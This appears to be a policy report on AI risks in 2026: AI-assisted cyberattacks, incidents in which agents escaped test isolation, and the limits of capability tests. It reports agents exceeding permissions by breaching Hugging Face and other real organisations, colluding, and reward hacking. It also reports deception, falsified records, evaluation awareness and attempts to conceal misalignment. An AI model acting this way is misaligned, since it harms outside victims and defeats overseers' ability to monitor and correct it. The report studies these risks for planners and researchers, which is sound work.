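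The workshop experts who judged attackers' use of AI to be incremental met in July 2025, months before Anthropic's disclosure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk*, which records their discussion, came out in January 2026. They reasoned that criminals who were already making plenty of money had little reason to build new tools. This is consistent with figures from the EU's cybersecurity agency, reported in ITPro's *Foreign states ramp up cyber attacks on EU*, which show that about 60% of intrusions began with deceptive messages.

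The argument became much weaker once somebody else had built the tool. In July 2026 a developer released ARTEX, a free program that connects AI models to ordinary security-testing software. It was meant for people testing systems with permission. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that, according to the FBI, attackers have used it since at least August, and some went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. According to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026), one Chinese espionage group used it against more than 200 organisations in 14 countries and got into at least nine. That is a poor success rate for hand-picked targets, but it matters less when each attempt takes little effort.

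IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) describes a campaign by AI agents that the security company Check Point studied from the attacker's side. The agents pursued 292 objectives without further prompting and found serious weaknesses, but the attacker earned nothing, partly because the agents sometimes mistook a routine system reply for a successful theft.

By the start of December, Canada, the European Commission and the British welfare department had disclosed AI-assisted attacks, according to ETV Bharat's *Canadian Government Detects Suspected AI-Assisted Cyberattack, Warns Some Services May Go Offline* (2026). The Canadian government said that many of the techniques were well known and that AI helped attackers use them more quickly. Microsoft similarly says that ARTEX adds no new techniques, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean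 Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (2026).

Later evidence has therefore superseded the experts' judgement on speed and scale, but not on technique. It is harder to say how much extra damage AI has done. According to *European Commission Targeted By AI Cyberattack* (Evans, 2026), Norway's security authority reported that successful attacks on businesses had tripled in six months, but that figure is not limited to attacks that used AI. In all of these cases, people chose to attack. Intrusions that AI agents carry out without orders raise a separate problem of control.

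### When would a cyberattack be catastrophic?

California's $1 billion threshold is too low to separate a costly cyberattack from a national catastrophe. NotPetya, destructive software that Russian military intelligence released against Ukraine in 2017, is usually considered the most expensive cyberattack on record. It spread to companies around the world, and the White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion, shared among many countries. A $100 billion threshold would be closer to the damage from an attack that would overwhelm a large state, and no known attack has come near that amount.

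| Event | Cause | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | Attack | $10 billion worldwide |
| Power failure in Texas, 2021 | Winter storm | $80–130 billion, including other storm losses |
| Change Healthcare, a US medical payments firm, 2024 | Attack | About $3 billion for its owner alone |
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | Faulty security update | $5.4 billion for the largest US companies |

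The estimates cover different things, so only their rough sizes are comparable. In Texas, millions of people lost power for days in freezing weather, the state counted 246 deaths, and losses approached or passed $100 billion. An attack that kept the power off for as long, in similar weather, could presumably do comparable harm. The publicly known attacks on power supplies caused much shorter outages. In December 2015, intruders cut off about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored supply within hours by operating the equipment by hand. *Artificial intelligence and energy security* (Baxter, 2025), a sponsored article, cites estimates that a one-day national blackout in the United Kingdom could cost billions of pounds, and one lasting more than a few days could cost tens of billions. Longer blackouts do much more harm because batteries, generator fuel and stocks of medicine run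 out.

AI could lengthen outages just by increasing the number of victims. Suppose that specialist crews can restore ten utilities a week. If attackers disable ten, the last is back after a week, and the total downtime is about five utility-weeks. If they disable 100, the last is back after ten weeks, and the total is about 500. Downtime grows a hundredfold when the number of victims grows tenfold, because they all wait for the same crews. The total is about N²/2r, where N is the number of victims and r is the number that crews can restore each week. This is a simplification, since some utilities can repair themselves, but it shows how a large number of ordinary attacks could overwhelm a country that could handle each one separately.

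Water is probably more exposed to this than power. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems. Many are too small to employ a security specialist, and human attackers had little reason to bother with most of them. An attack on one is a local emergency, and staff can often run the plant by hand for a while. An AI-assisted campaign against hundreds would be much more serious. Attackers hit American water treatment plants in July 2026, according to The Paypers' *EU Commission confirms AI-driven cyberattack* (2026), and in October they disabled refrigerators and freezers in hundreds of French supermarkets. Whether or not AI played a part, the supermarket case shows that attackers can reach many pieces of neglected equipment in one campaign. Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026) reports that Italy and Switzerland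 warned in late November of autonomous AI-driven attacks on organisations in critical infrastructure sectors.

Hospitals cope with an outage by postponing treatment and sending patients elsewhere. In 2024 a cyberattack on a company that ran blood tests for London hospitals delayed thousands of appointments, and one hospital trust later found that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death. If several neighbouring hospitals went down at once, they would have nowhere to send patients, and deaths could rise quickly.

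Finance has more money at stake but better means of recovery. Banks keep backup records and can reverse some payments, and regulators can suspend trading. The Epoch Times' *Canada Admits AI-Wielding Hackers Have Been Inside Its Networks For Weeks* (2026) mentions a $6 billion theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance but gives no details, so planners should wait for better evidence. A theft mostly moves money from the victim to the thief. A week-long payment outage would do broader harm, because people could not buy food or receive wages.

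Attackers' motives also limit the danger. Most criminals want money, and causing a lasting blackout is a poor way to make it. States with the skill to cause one have to fear retaliation, at least in peacetime. AI weakens this restraint to the extent that it gives the same skill to groups with less to lose. The closest public test of that skill is AISI's industrial range, an undefended simulation where 3 of 10 attempts succeeded. That result falls well short of showing that a model could keep a real grid down for days.

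### Can defenders keep up?

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to the Zero Energy result by telling organisations to fix flaws within hours instead of days, take offline any internet-facing system they can't patch or monitor, and review risk assessments from 2025 or earlier. It acknowledged that none of this advice is new. It also thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own.

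Patching within hours can itself cause outages. The CrowdStrike outage began when the company sent a faulty update to its customers' computers all at once. The Paypers reports that experts blame hurried patching for a nationwide halt to US flights that lasted several hours in 2026. Installing an update on a few machines first reduces this risk but takes time. Fast patching is also harder for power and water plants, which run some equipment for decades and may have to stop it to install an update.

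If developers give software companies and security teams the strongest models before the public, defenders can repair widely used programs before attackers have tools as good. This head start is shrinking. In July 2026 AISI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The NCSC expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. Many attackers do not wait for the best model. Most of the ARTEX installations that Check Point examined used cheap Chinese models, and one operator who met refusals from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 switched to a more permissive model. Vetting still keeps the strongest abilities away from most attackers for some months, and that delay is worth having if defenders use it.

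Whether attackers will keep their advantage is disputed. Several experts at the federation's meeting expected AI to help defenders fix flaws faster than attackers could exploit them, and expected attackers to turn to deceiving people instead. This is plausible for large software and cloud companies, which can search their code before release and update their products centrally. It is much less plausible for a small hospital or rural water company with old equipment and no security staff, where the attackers' advantage could last as long as the equipment does.

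The market is unlikely to correct this because, as the experts pointed out, a firm bears the full cost of its security while much of the benefit goes to others. Public money would therefore do the most good in places that cannot protect themselves, by paying to disconnect old control equipment from the internet, train staff to run plants by hand, and keep spare parts and repair crews that several utilities can share. In the calculation above, doubling the number of crews halves the total downtime, whether the cause is an AI agent, a human intruder or a storm.

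## Could AI systems cause a catastrophe by acting outside human control?

In July 2026, several hundred of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face although nobody had told them to. Anthropic and AISI soon reported similar but smaller incidents. The known damage was limited. The argument that AI systems could cause a catastrophe this way has four steps, and the incidents support the first two much better than the last two.

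### How a system comes to pursue the wrong thing

Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding results they can measure, but these are rarely exactly what they want. A system may find a way to score well that satisfies the literal goal but defeats its purpose. Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an old example in which a program played a boat-racing video game. It earned rewards for hitting targets, and it learned to hit the same ones repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

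The boat is a simple case of misalignment. Misalignment can also arise when the goal is well chosen, if the system learns a different aim that also earned the reward in training. It can happen without a malfunction and without anyone giving the system a harmful aim.

A boat going in circles is harmless, but modern agents can operate computers, which gives them many more ways to score well. OpenAI describes an agent that was asked to recreate a piece of software. It obtained the original, submitted a copy and received a high score. Such cheating becomes a security problem when the agent uses someone else's computers to do it.

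### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone and offline. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within five days, and divided up the work of cheating on the test. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the three researchers work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI let them examine its records.

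In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's data. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had a way to work out the answers. The agents expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the answers, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about that program. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

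OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered, agreed on the questions with the investigators, and could remove confidential material from the report. The investigators also relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. Still, those transcripts included the agents' step-by-step written reasoning, which outsiders seldom see. The finding on motive is fairly well supported as an account of what the agents wrote while they worked, but such writing does not always reflect everything that drives a model's behaviour.

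OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations. In the incident with the most serious impact, the model reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful program that 15 real systems then ran. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in records that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

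AISI discovered its case on 28 July, when its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Most of these actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so they should not be counted as 19 separate incidents. The agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%).

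These counts are weak evidence of how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere. AISI cannot yet estimate that, and it is checking its past tests for similar cases that went unnoticed.

Newer models can behave better than older ones. Anthropic built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. In the simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. These rates depend on the scenario, and models that recognise a test may behave differently outside it. But 30% is still high for a system that a company might run thousands of times a day.

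### Bad tests or bad models?

In every case, the people running the test had made mistakes or taken risks, and the models did things that a better-behaved system would not have done.

| Incident | Weaknesses in the test | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Some tasks were impossible; monitoring that OpenAI used elsewhere was not running | Broke through the barriers to the internet, worked together without permission and attacked an outside company |
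| Anthropic's four incidents | The prompt denied internet access, but a mistake had left it open; the prompt set no limits on where to look | Disregarded or misread signs that they were reaching real systems, or assumed that they had permission |
| AISI | Internet access was open on purpose; nobody watched the runs live; some prompts wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed | Tried to deceive real people and left accounts and instructions that other agents used |

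Impossible tasks seem to have contributed a great deal to the attack. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. If OpenAI had removed them, or trained its agents to report an impossible task and stop, the attack would probably have been much smaller or would not have happened. But impossible tasks cannot be the whole explanation, because AISI saw similar behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

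In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that reading after re-running Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident. When staff made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, given the same evidence without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

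Claude Opus 4.7 had a different fault. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Hints that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to proceed, so clearer instructions would probably have helped more with Opus 4.7 than with Mythos 5. Proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the harm in both cases, but it would not have corrected either model's fault.

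### From an intrusion to a catastrophe

The argument that such behaviour could lead to catastrophe runs as follows:

1. AI systems will sometimes pursue aims that nobody intended.
2. Some of them will have the access and the skill to act on those aims.
3. They will resist correction, or move too fast for people to correct them.
4. The damage will be vast.

There is now strong evidence that AI systems pursue unintended aims. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication and probing for forbidden shortcuts both became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. But the aims were narrow, since the agents were trying to pass a test, and Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond their assigned task.

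People who fear catastrophe reply that even a narrow goal can lead to one, because more access, more resources and freedom from interference help a system pursue almost any goal. The Hugging Face records contain a mild version of this. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access and login details for the group, while others volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own scores. Among 533 agents already active on the main message board, over 90% joined the attack, often after writing that it was outside their task. But a few refused and left, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data, so the tendency is strong in some conditions but not universal.

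There is also good evidence of access and skill, at least for computer networks. The agents gained administrator-level control over parts of Hugging Face's systems and, by 19 July, over one of OpenAI's own research clusters. But they were running without the protections in customers' versions. OpenAI estimates that its models are over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test when run with the ordinary ChatGPT set-up. Anthropic's models mostly got in through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords, so their success reflects the victims' weak security as much as the models' skill.

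The claim that AI systems resist correction is harder to support. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained falsified records of what an agent had done. These falsifications were small trials, and the agents reasoned about fooling the scoring program, not people, but the same trick could mislead a human investigator. In AISI's incident, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless after someone challenged it in public. Anthropic's models did not try to hide what they had done.

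So far, slow human responses have been a bigger problem than AI systems resisting control. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents leaving one another messages, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not grasp the importance of those messages. Their repairs incidentally cleared the message board, and agents had built another by 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that the company missed or failed to act on. An alert on 19 July led to a full investigation. At AISI, agents had been working for up to three days when the alarm came, but staff then stopped every run within an hour.

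Once people knew what was happening, they could end it. The attack on Hugging Face had faded when many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. Lasting independence would require a system to keep running on computers its developer cannot switch off, which these incidents do not show. METR had reached a similar judgement after assessing agents at four leading developers in February and March 2026. According to URIBurner's summary of that assessment, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, the agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised deployments but could not have made them able to withstand a determined effort to shut them down, though newer and more capable models have appeared since.

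AI systems could become much harder to correct if they did most of the work of building their successors. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, describe how misaligned agents inside a company might falsify safety experiments or divert computing power to their own research. Capabilities might also improve too quickly for the company or the government to prepare for each new danger. Clymer and colleagues call the routes to such rapid improvement speculative and accept that it may never happen.

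There is almost no evidence of AI systems causing vast damage outside human control. Clymer and colleagues count a capability as catastrophic if it could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people, and nothing in 2026 came close to that. A system outside human control would still need a way to do physical harm, for example with a pathogen or through a power grid. It would face the same obstacles as a human attacker, and would need people or machines to do any laboratory work.

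A smaller catastrophe is easier to imagine. The agents attacked a software company because they thought it held clues about their test. If they had expected to find those clues on a hospital network, they could have harmed patients while trying only to improve their score. How much damage they did would have depended on what they happened to disrupt.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how much the incidents should change a planner's estimate of the risk. Suppose the four steps have chances of 80%, 50%, 10% and 5%, each given that the earlier ones hold. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.2%. If the planner concludes from the incidents that the first two steps are certain, it rises to 0.5%. If new evidence instead raised only the third step, from 10% to 50%, the chance would rise fivefold, to 1%. The most valuable warning would therefore be a sign that people are losing the ability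 to notice and stop these systems, and another intrusion that ends when somebody halts the runs would add much less.

### Extinction, accidents or defective products

Some researchers believe that loss of control could end in human extinction. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) cites Paul Christiano, who in 2023 put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 50% and later became head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute. The figure is one expert's judgement, and "existential catastrophe" can include outcomes short of extinction. The paper also describes a scenario that begins with a company using an AI system to speed up its research tenfold because it fears a competitor. The system suggests improvements to its own containment that scientists cannot fully understand, and evaluators do not believe they could tell if it were lying. The paper treats this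 scenario as plausible enough to prepare for but does not estimate its likelihood.

Others expect accidents that better engineering can contain. Anthropic's first account of its incidents leaned this way, expressing "cautious optimism" about tighter controls and further work on alignment. This view has considerable merit because each incident had ordinary remedies, such as closing an internet connection or watching the runs. But three organisations with unusual expertise all failed to apply those remedies in time, and remedies can also fail. When Anthropic tried one of its newer monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 transcript, the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and no real harm was occurring. Anthropic has since revised its view but still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. OpenAI calls its own incident a "warning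 shot" and says that today's models make loss of control possible.

The two camps disagree mainly about the third step. Accidents should stay containable if people can keep checking AI systems as fast as the systems improve. But if AI-driven research improves the systems faster than people can check them, a company might not discover a failure until it was too late to correct it. The incidents cannot resolve this disagreement, because operators could still switch off the computers that the agents depended on.

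Jay Clayton, the head of President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, holds developers responsible for what their AI products do. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said in October of AI systems that hack websites (MeriTalk, 2026). He was speaking after the disclosure that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests, and his task force is considering mandatory incident reports. On Clayton's view, a developer is not excused because its agents acted autonomously. OpenAI would not be excused for its models' breach of Hugging Face's systems either, even though Hugging Face's chief executive saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

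A practical advantage of this approach is that courts and regulators need not decide what an AI system was trying to do. It suits accidents whose costs a company can pay. It works less well for catastrophes, because a company that would be bankrupted by $500 billion in damages has no more financial reason to prevent a $5 trillion accident than a $500 billion one. Liability can therefore support rules that apply before an accident but cannot replace them.

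### Can researchers fix the problem?

AI can do some of the work of correcting alignment failures, perhaps quickly. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* described work in an Anthropic fellowship programme on ten known failures, including deception, power seeking and reward hacking, for which researchers already had tests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to retrain a small model, tried them out, compared scores and tried again for up to two days.

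The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on tests that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score on deception and a perfect score, compared with 20% for human researchers. If a model had started at 40 out of 100, the final scores would have been 91 and 52.

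The comparison was uneven because the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours each to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the automated figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The study's cost finding is more useful for budgeting. An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the human participants were paid $150 an hour.

Success on these ten failures is only weak evidence about unidentified ones, because the agents worked by improving a score, and an unknown failure has no score. Even for a known failure, training against one test did not improve results on others, so the agents needed several. Fixing one failure can also make another worse. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements last through extensive further training, which is when OpenAI saw unauthorised behaviour increase.

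The automated researchers cheated on their own task as well. The study's monitors confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that re-ran the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result. Chen and colleagues warn that a system trying harder to evade detection might succeed.

Anthropic's incidents show how testing can miss a failure that no one anticipated. Before July, its staff had never tested a hacking exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real and had no permitted solution, so pre-release checks gave no warning of how badly Mythos 5 would behave. The company has since added such a test. It also found that extra alignment training reduced biased reasoning on an evaluation that the training had not used, which suggests some of the improvement carries over to closely related situations. But the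 newer models' rate of about 30% in the simulated incident is still well above zero, and the next failure may have little in common with this one.

Isolation and monitoring cover more cases, because closing a connection stops an agent from using it, whatever the agent's reasons. They are also available now. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though it made that estimate with hindsight. For its most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It also paused some training while it strengthened its defences. A government could ask every frontier developer to meet a similar standard and send its own testers to check whether the shutdown works.

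Better alignment is still worth funding, because agents need access to real systems to do useful jobs and no developer can isolate them completely. The automated methods make progress on known failures cheap enough that money is unlikely to be the main constraint. Public funds would probably add more by paying people to look for failures that no test covers yet, including through independent investigations with a wider scope than OpenAI allowed in July. Anthropic has given METR an initial eight weeks and access to transcripts from outside the period of its incidents, which should make it easier to find out whether the same behaviour occurred elsewhere.

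## Do tests reveal dangerous capabilities in time?

Tests can miss a model's capabilities, just as Anthropic's missed Mythos 5's recklessness. Planners need to learn of a dangerous capability early enough to act, and protections such as training repair crews or passing a screening law take months or years. Warning time is the time between the first reliable sign of a capability and the point when people who would misuse it can get it. If that is shorter than the time a protection takes to build, the protection comes too late. For this reason, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 CNAS report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, calls a wait-and-see approach "woefully inadequate" for many AI risks, though it accepts that early rules will have to rest on projections.

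Current tests can show that an AI system has a dangerous capability, but they are much worse at ruling one out. They also seldom give as much warning as a large government programme needs.

### Abilities that nobody designed or noticed

An emergent capability appears as developers train larger or better models, although nobody designed the models to have it. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which it announced in 2020, to predict the next word in a text, but the largest version could also add three-digit numbers correctly about 80% of the time, while smaller versions mostly failed. A latent capability is already present in a model, but nobody has yet found how to bring it out. In 2022, Kojima and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic questions, and the score of an existing, unchanged model rose from about 18% to 79%. Emergent capabilities make it hard to know before training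 what a model will be able to do, and users may discover latent ones after testers have finished.

Some abilities seem to emerge suddenly only because of how testers score them. If a task has ten steps and any error causes failure, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task in about 11% of attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds in about 60%. A tester who records only completed tasks sees a sudden jump. Counting completed steps, as AISI does on its cyber ranges, can reveal the improvement earlier.

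General measures of progress are less useful for judging particular abilities. OpenAI recently published its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text before the later stages of training, and proposed it as a basis for shared safety standards. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi points out that the figure hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training. He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of perplexity.

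Encryption may be a current example. In December 2026, after recent advances in cryptography, the US government and eight large technology companies urged a rapid move to encryption that could withstand quantum computers. In *AI #197*, Zvi took this as a reminder that AI will gain abilities nobody had considered, but he wrote before the details were clear.

### What success and failure show

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, testers choose tasks, such as breaking into a practice network, that stand in for a harmful activity, and decide what counts as success. They connect the model to software tools and look for the prompts and settings that bring out its best performance, a step called elicitation. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the process for a broader set of software tasks. METR adjusts the set-up on a small group of tasks, then runs the model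 six times on each task in a larger group, about 1,000 runs in all. It also checks whether the model cheated or ran out of computing budget. The runs could in theory finish in a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

If a model completes a dangerous task without cheating, it can do that task, at least under the test's conditions. A failure is harder to interpret because the model may lack the ability, the testers may have chosen poor tools or stopped too early, or the model may have deliberately underperformed.

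For example, suppose a planner thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack an ability. A test detects the ability 60% of the time when the model has it, and gives a false alarm 2% of the time when the model lacks it. If the model succeeds on the test, the planner's estimate that it has the ability should rise from 50% to 97%, whereas a failure should lower the estimate only to 29%.

Attackers can also try more often than testers. If a model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, a tester who runs it six times has about a 6% chance of seeing it succeed. An attacker who can make 500 attempts without being stopped is almost certain to succeed at least once.

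### Models are outgrowing the tests

METR, like AISI, rates a task by how long a skilled person needs to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. More recent estimates put the doubling time at about four months.

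METR fits a curve in which a model's chance of success, p, falls as tasks get longer. One way to write it is p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which p is 50%) and b determines how steeply p falls. To estimate h reliably, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than h, including long ones that the model fails.

By 2026, METR was running out of tasks long enough to test the most capable models. In May, it warned that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because only 5 of its 228 tasks were that long. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration of the preceding months might be real or a statistical artefact.

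Cheating made the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol even less certain. In June, METR (2026) got 11.3 hours when it counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR considers none of the three estimates robust, but it judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

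The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about four and a half doublings, or a year and a half of progress at the four-month rate. A planner who relied on this measurement could be wrong by that much about when a capability will arrive. Ordinary statistical errors matter far less. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons. This lowered them by up to 20%, equivalent to less than six weeks of progress.

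METR has since added harder tasks. Its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer and more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. People therefore still have to do much of the test writing, which is slow. AISI worked on Zero Energy for months.

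### When a model recognises the test

Harder tasks do not help if a model recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behaves differently as a result. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. This suggests that the problem can grow during training without anyone intending it, although one experimental run does not show how released models behave, and a model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour.

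METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment too. OpenAI had also told METR about internal incidents, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught such behaviour, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If future models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, since the models might have learned to avoid detection. A clean result could therefore mean either that a model behaves well or that it hides its misbehaviour, and METR thinks that only deep access to a company's internal systems would make it possible to tell which.

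Testers judge whether a model recognises that it is being tested partly by reading the reasoning it writes as it works. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its model's reasoning had become less monitorable, meaning that a reader could detect misbehaviour from it less reliably. If this continues, a fall in measured test awareness might mean that models recognise fewer tests, or just that they mention being tested less often.

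### Nine doublings in three years

Three years is not especially long for a government programme. If the length of tasks that AI models can complete doubles every four months, it doubles nine times in three years, growing by a factor of 512. Models that can do one-hour tasks when the programme begins could then do tasks of 512 hours, or about three months of full-time work, when it ends. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, task length would grow by a factor of about 35.

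The same arithmetic shows when a protective programme would have to start. If models became dangerous in some field once they could do 160-hour tasks, about a month's work, a three-year programme would have to begin when they could do only 19-minute tasks. Few finance ministries would fund one that early. At the seven-month rate, it could wait until models could do tasks of about four and a half hours.

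The 160-hour figure is invented, because task length does not measure danger: a month-long accounting job is harmless, while a short piece of advice might help someone with a pathogen. METR's tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) therefore extended the measure to areas such as self-driving. A time horizon also does not measure whether an attacker can obtain materials or wants to do harm.

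The trend may not hold either, and it may already overstate what models can do in practice. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on real research work at Google and OpenAI. It finds that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment in the models' favour, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Projections from benchmarks are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. It also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the METR trend implies.

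This is strong evidence against treating benchmark hours as hours of real work. But for warning time, his finding about growth matters more than the gap. If real performance also doubled every four months, a 40-fold gap would close in about 21 months. The figures are also less reassuring about cyberattacks, because models do best on tasks with clear success criteria, and an attacker can easily check whether a break-in worked and try again.

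Forecasts have also underestimated progress. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. Planners should plan for both the four-month and the seven-month rate, and check each year which fits better.

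### Ways to gain time

| Response | What it could detect | How early |
|---|---|---|
| Precautionary thresholds | Nothing new, but they trigger safeguards on weaker evidence | Before a test proves the danger |
| Outside evaluators inside companies | Abilities of unreleased models; faster progress; some concealment | Weeks to months before release |
| Monitoring after release | Misuse, and latent abilities that users find | Once somebody has begun to use the ability |
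| Intelligence on foreign models | Large training projects; test results, if sources are good | Possibly a year or more for a large project, much less for a specific ability |

A lower precautionary threshold gives a company more time to prepare. If the company acts when a model can complete tasks one-eighth as long as those it considers dangerous, it has three doublings left, or a year if task length doubles every four months. A lower threshold also causes more false alarms and more delay for harmless models. OpenAI accepted these drawbacks when it applied its "High" biological label as a precaution.

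A threshold also needs a measurement precise enough to show when a model has crossed it. Anthropic plans to tighten security and monitoring by the time AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 it said it did not believe its models had reached that point. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November. As Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. The range lies on both sides of Anthropic's threshold, so even with 11 weeks of inside access, METR did not settle whether the company had crossed it.

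That access still produced a warning that could not have come from tests of public models. METR saw scores from three unreleased models, the first of which finished training in July, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Other companies besides Anthropic have given such access. Google, Meta and OpenAI also provided their most capable internal models for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and OpenAI has since announced that it will allow some form of embedded evaluators.

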